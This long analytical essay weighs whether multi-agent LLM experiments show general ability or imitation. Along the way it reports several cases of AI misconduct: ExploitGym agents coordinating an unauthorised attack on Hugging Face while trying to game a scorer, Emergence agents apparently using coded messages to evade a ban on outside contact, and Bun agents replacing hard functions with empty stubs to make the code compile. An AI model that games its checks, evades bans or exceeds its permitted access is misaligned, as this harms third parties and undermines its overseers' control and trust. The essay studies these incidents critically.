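Flint Ashery and colleagues have shown that the models were not simply reciting the group's outcome, since no textbook describes Llama-3.1 agents abandoning Q for M. But Barrie and Törnberg are right that the experiment can't show that the agents worked out for themselves how to coordinate. They add that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, so people also play from prior knowledge. Such knowledge is useful, but using it differs from learning an unfamiliar task.

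This dispute has limited bearing on forecasts of AGI because the naming game requires so little intelligence. In the standard mathematical model, agents that only add words to a list and delete them also reach agreement, and their progress closely tracks the LLMs'. With two letters and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. A table of the model's choice probabilities for each record could therefore replace the model, and would in effect be Block's look-up table for this game. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) does essentially this, replaying the game from stored tables of four models' choices.

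### Changing the rules

Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. A better test changes the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour loses points. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with several games and twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download.

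One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally, refusal leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so it should reject any offer below 40. Only the one model with special training in reasoning set its threshold correctly. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold. Having no threshold looks more like inability than recitation, since a model that had memorised how people play should at least refuse very low offers.

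Bin Tareaf's naming game had 24 agents and ten names, like the original, but at first every agent saw the names in the same order. Agents agreed quickly because they already favoured the same names and hardly needed to influence one another. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached agreement reliably.

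This supports the original experiment, which shuffled its lists from the start. It also shows how easily a shared bias can be mistaken for social behaviour. In an extreme case, when Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the entire alphabet, their agents overwhelmingly picked A in the first game, so there was little left to negotiate.

The same paper compares agents with people over ten rounds of a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. People typically start by contributing about half and then give less. Eight of eleven models were close to the human figure in the first round, but none matched the human figure at the end. Training on descriptions of such experiments could teach a model a plausible first contribution without teaching it how people respond to one another over later rounds.

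Bin Tareaf's paper is a single-author preprint, and all the models ran on one consumer graphics card. Much larger models might do better, especially since the only tested model trained to reason did best on the altered ultimatum game.

### Eight worlds and their jargon

The New York company Emergence gave its agents much more freedom than agents have in the naming game, where they can only choose a name. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's earlier paper, argued that most tests of agents resemble exams and end within hours, whereas the behaviour that matters may take weeks to develop.

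Emergence released a second study in September 2026. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, the study ran eight virtual worlds, each starting with ten agents. In seven worlds all the agents used the same developer's model, and the eighth mixed models from different developers. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted, in most cases for 16 days. They had memory, more than 120 tools and access to real news. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed (Exame, 2026).

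Nobody told the agents in Emergence's worlds to invent a language, but one agent would introduce an expression and others would adopt it. By contrast, two ElevenLabs voice agents switched from speech to electronic sounds in 2025 because their instructions told them to. In Emergence's worlds, agents running on Claude called independent reviewers "cold hands", and one wrote of a paper that had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time. It apparently meant that three reviews had made the paper more accurate. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports 1,065 uses of "name-first", which meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. It also reports that agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times for an independent check that settles a dispute.

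Other expressions, such as "mouthless action-change", were harder to interpret. According to The Insider, which read the full report, other language models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The percentages are therefore automated estimates. They do not measure how often people tried to understand a message and failed, though La Nación and Exame both write that researchers could not understand a large share of the messages.

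| Model | Unclear messages, according to The Insider | Unclear messages in the early days, according to La Nación |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | Almost 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Not given | Up to 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Not given | Almost always below 5% |

The seventh single-model world, which ran on Grok 4.3, died out on the fourth day. The first column of figures may show averages over the whole run and the second may show peaks, but neither outlet explains why the columns differ.

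Satya Nitta, who heads Emergence, told La Nación that there was considerable evidence of deception. Emergence had forbidden agents to contact the world outside the simulation. In Claude's world, he said, the agents stopped using the word "contact" but kept pursuing it in coded messages. Evading the ban this way would be more serious than using shared jargon. However, Emergence is promoting its own technical remedy for unsafe agents, and The Insider writes that, according to the report, shared jargon does not by itself indicate concealment.

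Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, also argues that the study does not show deliberate hiding or an entirely new language. He co-authored the naming-game paper and might be expected to welcome a dramatic result, which makes his caution somewhat more credible. He also notes that Emergence ran each world only once.

### Why were the messages hard to follow?

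The linguist Niall Curry suggests that agents may simplify their language to reduce computing costs and work more efficiently, according to an Antena 3 report on an article in The Guardian. This fits the term "cold read" well, since a group of agents that constantly check each other's work benefits from a short name for checking.

Agents can create a shorthand when they have a reason to. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents had to handle an emergency in which each knew different things and a budget limited their communication. When they also had a stage to review what had gone wrong, the more capable models developed new, non-English languages with rules for forming new expressions. New agents could learn these languages, including some whose models were too weak to create one.

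This is the most interesting of these results for the learning definition of AGI. A language that agents have just invented cannot be in the training text, so a newcomer has to learn it from examples. The language may be unusually easy to learn, though, because a similar model designed it.

But shorthand is a poor explanation of Emergence's most puzzling messages. One of them, "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", is neither short nor obviously useful. (Demurrage is a charge for keeping a ship or container too long.)

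Repeated copying is another possible cause. If agents imitate the style of the messages in their prompts, a small mannerism can grow, as the two Claudes' spiritual leaning seems to have done. In Mistral's world, agents used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times as a reminder that the record preserves past actions. If all ten agents survived for 16 days, each used it about 31 times a day on average, far more often than a reminder would be needed.

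However, Mistral's messages were among the clearest, so copying can spread a phrase without making it obscure. It is also unclear whether messages became harder to understand over time. The Insider reports that they did, but if its percentages are averages for the whole run, La Nación's higher early figures imply that later messages were clearer on average. Steadily accumulating drift would produce the opposite pattern.

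The third possibility is that the models learned the style in training. All the worlds had the same rules, yet messages from Gemini, GPT and Claude were much less clear than those from Qwen and Mistral. The mixed world offers some indirect evidence that habits from training can persist when agents interact with other models, although it concerns saving money, not language. Qwen and DeepSeek agents saved more cautiously than others in their own worlds, and they continued to do so in the mixed world.

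With only one run per model, part of the difference between worlds could be due to chance. In the naming game, identical agents sometimes settled on different letters, and an odd metaphor on the first day might have changed how agents throughout a world communicated. Nitta's view that more advanced models communicate more opaquely has the same problem, because he compared only a handful of worlds. The most opaque one also ran on a Flash model, from Google's faster and cheaper line.

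The agents most likely picked up the style in training and reinforced it by copying one another, though many of the terms that observers could decode were probably used for convenience. Emergence could test this by having a program rewrite every message in plain English before delivering it. If the agents still wrote obscurely, the style would be coming from the model, but if they began to write clearly, they had probably been copying one another.

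### From the laboratory to an open forum

An experimenter can make such a change and run the world again, but nobody can rerun the first week of Moltbook. Critics can also check the work when the prompts are published, as Barrie and Törnberg did with the naming game. If a population settles on M in a single naming game, the choice looks arbitrary, and only many runs can show that the model is biased towards M.

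Small details of an experiment can change its result. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which a prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. With another model, writing the persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped conventions from forming. Most changes in presentation had little effect, but changes to what the agents were told altered their behaviour in about half of the comparisons. On an open forum, thousands of owners vary both what their agents are told and how it is presented.

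Results also depend on group size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify a model's bias, create a new one or override its original preference, and that the effect of adding agents is not proportional to their number. An experiment with ten agents is therefore a poor guide to a forum with more than 100,000. Experiments can establish that agents are able to settle on a name or coin a useful term, and under which instructions they do so. Only observation of open settings can establish how often this would happen among strangers that run on different models, with private instructions and owners who sometimes step in.

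## What does it show when agents cooperate and get something done?

When agents agree on a letter or coin an expression, the result exists only in their messages, but if they write a program, anyone can run it without reading those messages. Several groups of agents produced results of this kind in 2026, and the best-documented is an attack that nobody ordered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended.

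On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents gained control of parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

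Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Agents on the board dropped their own lines of work within hours of reading about a new one, whereas on Moltbook nobody could show that reading other agents' posts changed what an agent did later. The agents on the board were an unusual group, though, since most had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

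Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, so authorship isn't in doubt as it is with Moltbook.

### What were the agents after?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information on how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it as required. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, so they searched Hugging Face for records of earlier test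 runs that might show how to satisfy the scorer.

METR's evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI agents read each transcript and listed every reason for joining that appeared in it.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
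| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave both of the first two reasons, so Fortune's account was incomplete but not far off. When the AI readers had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The readers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading. Even an accurate reading would rely on chains of thought, which are limited as evidence. There is good evidence that the agents were trying to pass their test, but not for the exact split between motives.

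Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it".

### How well did they cooperate?

One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It divided the work of fooling the scorer into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts contained an assignment traceable to this coordinator.

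The agents also developed rules for shared property. Files had owners, and an agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner had the right to replace the file. The second agent looked up how the group had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead.

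All this is much better evidence of skill than an agent on a forum telling another to wait, because an order on the board referred to a real file and the agents could lose work if they ignored it.

The board also gives some support to the theory that a network of agents could have abilities its members lack. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees its own scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped, which let the others learn from it. METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. It also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and that its AI readers may have exaggerated how well the agents worked together.

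The check the agents were trying to fool did not exist. OpenAI had not set the scorer to examine how an agent obtained its answer, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had on the first night. Hundreds of them worked for days on a problem they had inferred from a paper, and METR never saw them find a general solution. They had a sensible reason to believe the check existed, and testing that belief would have meant risking a final submission. Still, the group was much better at carrying out its plan than at questioning the assumption behind it.

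### Which causes fit?

People created the conditions for the attack. OpenAI removed safeguards, handed out impossible tasks by mistake and gave some agents enough budget to run for days. However, METR found no sign that a person told the agents to set up a board or attack a company. The orders they followed came from other agents. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may have made them more likely to follow such orders.

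Imitation explains much of the agents' style. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its chain of thought, and others discussed owners, deadlines and teams as if they worked in an office. Imitation may also explain some of the inventions. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the growing list of messages and created one too, apparently without knowing about the first, and this time the idea spread. Mailboxes are not new, but the agents adopted them when they had a practical use for them.

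The best explanation of what the agents did over those days is that they were pursuing a task, as they had learned to do through training with reward. OpenAI calls their actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests, and its report traces the message boards back to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and leaving their own. The research model was being trained during this period.

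This history makes the incident weaker evidence of general ability. If an agent had never seen such a board and worked out how to organise hundreds of other agents on it, that would be impressive under the learning definition of AGI. The July agents may instead have been extending behaviour they had already learned. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear whether reward had strengthened it.

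Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the group, which doesn't fit the simple view that each agent pursues its own score. But these agents often had less to lose than this suggests. Agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose because the target had already seen an answer that the agents thought would disqualify it. Training in collaboration, or a helpful persona, could explain the remaining willingness to take risks.

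### Porting Bun

Agents did much of the organising on the board, but a person organised the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun's code was mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors.

The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up to 64 at a time, in about 50 automated workflows. In 11 days, they translated 535,496 lines of Zig. The translated code passed all of Bun's existing tests, which on Linux make more than a million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. The post on Bun's site gives a cost of about $165,000 and an estimate that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

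Each piece of work went through the same steps:

1. One agent wrote the code.
2. Two others looked for faults. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.
3. A fourth agent made the corrections.

Copies of one model may overlook the same mistakes, but the tests checked the work without relying on any model's judgment. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

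Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, so the agents had an unusually well-qualified supervisor. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. About two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused it. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours. He did most of his work this way, changing the process and leaving the agents to fix the code.

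The port introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents translated a check that also contained a necessary step. Zig always runs such a check, but the Rust version leaves it out of the finished product, so the program worked during development and failed for users. An agent that closely follows the wording of the original is quite likely to make this mistake, though a human translator might make it too.

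Sumner has a stake in how this work is seen, because he is employed by Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025. The estimate of three engineers for a year is also his own. But outsiders can check the product. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding tool had used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of the tool.

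The port is strong evidence that agents can program, find errors and follow detailed rules across a very large project. This counts towards the professional definition of AGI, but such work is only part of a software engineer's job. The old program already defined what the new one should do in almost every situation, and Sumner had decided that the translation was worth attempting.

### Research without an answer to copy

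Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work for which no such model existed. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, had an agent write its own paper on each, and asked the original authors to grade the results as conference submissions. The findings were not online, so they could not have been in the training text. One question was about the structure and control of LLM personas, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

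Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, the scaffold that many Moltbook agents used. For each paper, it had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra day and asked for a more readable draft.

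The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. On personas, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. On tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

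Cooperation among agents did not solve the problem. The AI reviewer that checked each draft never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults the human graders later found. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the writing agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Sumner had changed the process when his agents went wrong, but no agent in this group decided that the research needed a new direction.

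Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw probably did not cause them. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. A successful project usually combines skill at running experiments with skill at choosing them. The agents in this study could build and run almost any experiment, but could not tell which ones would answer the question.

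The agents were at least honest about their results. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

### Successes that never happened

In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in 2025, several agents each have a computer, share a chat and work towards a goal while the public watches. By Sage's account, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first project. In a later one, they wrote a story and organised a reading in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended. Sage chose the goals, viewers could offer advice in the chat, and a human volunteer hosted the reading.

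While planning the event, an agent referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people, and other agents spent time looking for it. A false report can spread through a group as easily as a true one if each agent relies on what the others write. The money and the audience are better evidence than anything the agents wrote about their progress, because they depended on donors and visitors taking action. This evidence shows that agents could send messages, use websites and keep a simple project going with help from people. The models of 2025 were also considerably weaker than those that ported Bun.

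### Why results count for more than talk

A translated program can fail in thousands of places, whereas readers can't catch a mistake in a forum post about consciousness. Passing a million checks is therefore hard to explain unless the agents had real programming skill. Cooperation is also more demanding in one respect, because each agent has to leave its work in a state that the next one can use, and the next step is likely to fail if the agent only sounds like a competent colleague.

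But almost all of this success was in software, where training text is plentiful and developers can automatically reward a model for code that works. The agents also did best when a check outside their conversation could reveal their mistakes. Bun's agents had the tests, but the agents on the message board had no feedback on their belief about the scorer, and the research agents had no automatic test of whether a question was worth pursuing. Most work outside programming is more like the last two cases, so skill that depends on such feedback could be extremely valuable and still fall well short of general ability.

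The number of agents involved adds only limited evidence. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face ran almost entirely on one model and shared their discoveries, so their attack is closer to one demonstration of skill than to 700. No one compared these groups with a single agent that had the same tools and budget. METR has good reason to think that the group on the board could do things its members could not do alone, but in Bun's case, the 64 agents may mainly have sped up the work.

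## Which observations would tell ability from imitation?

Bun's tests could show whether the agents' code worked, but most of what agents do has no such test, and observers have to infer its cause from the behaviour alone. Animal psychologists have had this problem for over a century, and their best-known case involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When von Osten asked for a sum, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. Deliberate fraud was unlikely, because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away.

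The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation, which he published in 1907, by varying what the questioner knew. For an addition problem, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Overall, Hans got 89% of answers right when von Osten knew them and only 6% when he didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner, so he must have been getting the answers by sight.

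Pfungst then watched the questioners. Without realising it, they tensed slightly as Hans tapped, then relaxed and raised their heads a little when he reached the right number. Pfungst later took the horse's place, tapping while someone concentrated on a number, and saw the same jerk of the head at the final tap.

Hans's skill was reading people. Pfungst discovered this by varying who knew the answer to a sum. A horse that can add should do equally well whoever knows the answer, while a horse that reads people depends on someone around it knowing.

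The same precaution can also confirm an ability. The owners of Rico, a border collie, said he understood more than 200 words. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues put objects in one room and had the owner ask for them from another room, so that nobody could give Rico a hint by looking at the right one. He fetched 37 out of 40 objects correctly.

An agent's prompt contains hints, including the persona file, the site's checklist and the other agents' posts. The agent's owner may be unaware of their effect, just as von Osten was unaware that his head movements cued his horse, Clever Hans, to stop tapping.

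### Preferring the simpler explanation

In the 1890s, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it adequately. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, favours Pfungst's explanation, because watching a man's head is a lower process than adding. When an AI agent posts about founding a religion, the canon favours explaining the post as the continuation of a familiar genre rather than as part of a plan to win followers.

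However, the canon can bias a judge, because it guards against crediting an animal with too much ability but not against crediting it with too little. The behaviourists took this caution furthest. According to an article in Asterisk, John Watson called on psychologists in 1913 to study only what they could observe from outside and measure. A researcher with that attitude could watch an intelligent animal for years without discovering its intelligence.

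The bias is worse with LLMs because someone can always offer the lower explanation that the training text contained something similar. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so this is very hard to disprove. It also isn't clear which explanation is simpler. Remembering the answer to one multiplication is simpler than working it out, but this is no longer true when a model would have to remember a million answers instead of having a procedure that produces them.

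Morgan allowed the higher explanation when there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher ability. The sensible way to use his canon is therefore to test the lower explanation first and reject it if its predictions fail, rather than accept it merely because someone can think of it.

### When the training text contains the signs

Unlike Hans the horse, a language model can learn from written descriptions of the behaviour it is tested for. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain why this matters in an essay that YFile (2023) excerpts. They were writing about sentience, but their argument applies to any sign that people have described in writing. The training data of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. A system that learns to write what a person would write will reproduce those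 descriptions, whether or not it has any feelings. Birch and Andrews call this gaming, although the system need not intend to deceive anyone.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts research on LLMs with research on animals. Researchers studying a mouse don't have to worry that it knows everything people find persuasive. The same behaviour can therefore be good evidence in a mouse but almost worthless as evidence in an LLM.

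Andrews and Birch ask whether anything a model says could still count as evidence, and consider a model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt. Claude Opus 4 came fairly close to this when it drifted into talk of cosmic unity. Later models lost the habit, so this kind of persistence can come from a trained persona.

Signs of ability are harder to game, provided the problem is really new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of progress towards AGI, describes a case of probable contamination. The foundation's two earlier tests used puzzles on coloured grids, which models receive as rows of integers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its chain of thought. The puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt had neither mentioned it nor named the test.

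A hidden puzzle can resemble ones a model has trained on, even if nobody outside the foundation has seen it. A developer can have the model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones, millions of times over.

### Six tests and what each explanation predicts

Changing the conditions, as Pfungst did, is still the best approach. The table lists six ways to do this with agents, and the result to expect from each if the behaviour came mainly from human direction, imitation or general ability.

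| Test | Human direction | Imitation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona and instructions | The behaviour stops or changes subject | It continues if the setting still suggests it | The skill remains, though the agent may have no reason to use it |
| Hide the familiar surface of the task | It continues if the person's orders still apply | It weakens or disappears | It changes little |
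| Change the rules so that the well-known response fails | It changes when the person changes the orders | The agent gives the well-known response anyway | The agent finds a response that works |
| Require a costly or lasting commitment | It lasts while the person insists | The talk continues but the conduct lapses | The agent keeps going if its goal justifies the cost |
| Check effects outside the conversation | Effects appear where the person acts or gives orders | There are few effects beyond the text | Effects match what the agent set out to do |
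| Compare stronger and weaker models in the same scaffold | They attempt much the same things | They differ in style more than in results | Results improve with ability on unfamiliar tasks |

The most direct way to check whether people are directing an agent's behaviour is to remove their instructions. Wilson and colleagues showed how much one persona file can change that behaviour. Researchers can't remove every instruction, because an agent without a prompt does nothing, so they have to try several neutral prompts and see which behaviour stays the same. Even then, the developers' training still affects what the agent does.

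Rewording a task can make it harder as well as less familiar. If an agent fails on the new version, researchers should check that people can still do it, or they may mistake a confusing description for a lack of ability. A model may also recognise the original task despite the rewording, as Barrie and Törnberg feared with the naming game, so changing the rules is the safer test.

A penalty tests an agent's commitment only if it affects the task the agent is pursuing, as a smaller budget or a lower score would. Effects outside the conversation show that something happened, but a person rather than the agent may have caused it. If the stronger model in a comparison also has a better scaffold, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result.

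In every row, an agent that has practised thousands of similar tasks will match the last column until it is given a task unlike them. The results are therefore evidence of general ability only when the tests use unfamiliar material.

### Agents that announce a strike

Human direction completely explains the strike that the "World's First Union of AI Agents" held at Grand Central Terminal in New York on 1 April 2026, according to EIN Presswire (2026). The union had banners, a manifesto and five demands, including the right to a well-constructed prompt. Its spokesperson was Omni the Octopus, the mascot of CambrianEdge.ai. The announcement, which also appears in MarTech Series as *World’s First Union of AI Agents Stages Protest at Grand Central Terminal*, offers readers the company's free assessment of how ready they are for AI.

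Agents on Moltbook discussed unions, strikes and collective bargaining, but LRI Online, a labour-relations newsletter, noted real doubt about whether people were steering them. A controlled experiment is therefore more useful for telling ability from imitation.

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026), each agent was "Worker C" in a team that summarised documents. The study ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. For the others, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manners and whether workers who performed poorly might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards, the agents answered a political survey and wrote tweets and opinion articles.

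Overworked agents expressed slightly less faith in the system, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (2–5%). Sonnet's shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which sounds larger because its answers varied so little. Sonnet was also the only model to become more favourable to unions. In the agents' writing, "unionize" was one of the words that best distinguished the overworked group.

The researchers gave the agents no political instructions, which rules out the most obvious kind of human direction. But the prompt supplied a worker, a manager and pointless drudgery, and training text contains many stories like this that the agents could have imitated. Imas and colleagues suggest that the agents adopted the persona of people who do grinding work. Unfair pay and rude managers had little effect, which imitation explains less well because they are just as common in stories about labour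 disputes. The likely reason is that five or six rejections added far more text to the prompt than a line about pay did.

The experiment measured what agents wrote, not whether they worked less, so it can't answer Fortune's question of whether AI's ghost in the machine might be "a slacker". One overworked Gemini agent left a note for its successor about "the feeling of having no voice", but advised it to comply and "simply execute the task as given".

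Suppose ten agents that share a queue of documents announce that they will stop work on Monday. The tests would go like this:

1. Read the prompts and persona files, then restart the agents without anything that mentions labour or protest. If the announcement doesn't recur over many runs, someone's instructions probably caused it.
2. Give the agents the same workload without workers, managers or pay. A program simply returns each item with a code. An imitator should now have much less to say about unions.
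3. Give the agents a goal that the returned items frustrate, such as finishing within a budget, and make striking useless. The system passes abandoned items to other agents, but relaxes its standard if three agents report the same fault. Imitators would walk out anyway, while agents that understood their situation would file the reports.
4. Reduce the budget of any agent that stops, and see who is still on strike after a week and several restarts.
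5. On Monday, look at the queue. If the agents complete as many documents as before, there is no strike.
6. Repeat all this with a weaker and a stronger model in the same scaffold. Better coordination from the stronger model would count for more than angrier posts.

Step 3 has to give the agents a goal because a very capable agent might otherwise have no reason to strike. Without that goal, their continuing to work would be no evidence that they couldn't have organised a strike.

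Memory complicates step 4. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, overworked agents wrote notes for later agents, and the agents that read these notes also expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy. A strike could last for weeks in the same way, with each restart putting the previous agent's complaint into the next agent's prompt. To find out whether the notes were sustaining the strike, researchers would have to delete them from some agents' files.

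Agents' statements about strikes so far are consistent with imitation and, in some cases, human direction. Steps 3 and 5 are most likely to change that conclusion.

### Games without instructions

The best current evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, which applies several of these tests together. It is a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike the others and existing video games, and kept most of the games private.

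The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a good human player needs *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%, and a level it doesn't finish counts as zero. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

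At the test's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get the same score without winning any game if it finished only the first level in 30% of games and took twice as many moves as a person. First levels are deliberately easy, and random play sometimes finishes them.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that some people can solve each one, since the foundation kept a game if at least two of ten members of the public finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making that figure look low, but given the rule for choosing games, we should expect a score well below 100%.

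Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for the same new model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal scaffold, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it grows long. The table shows the results by how much the model was set to reason before acting.

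| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

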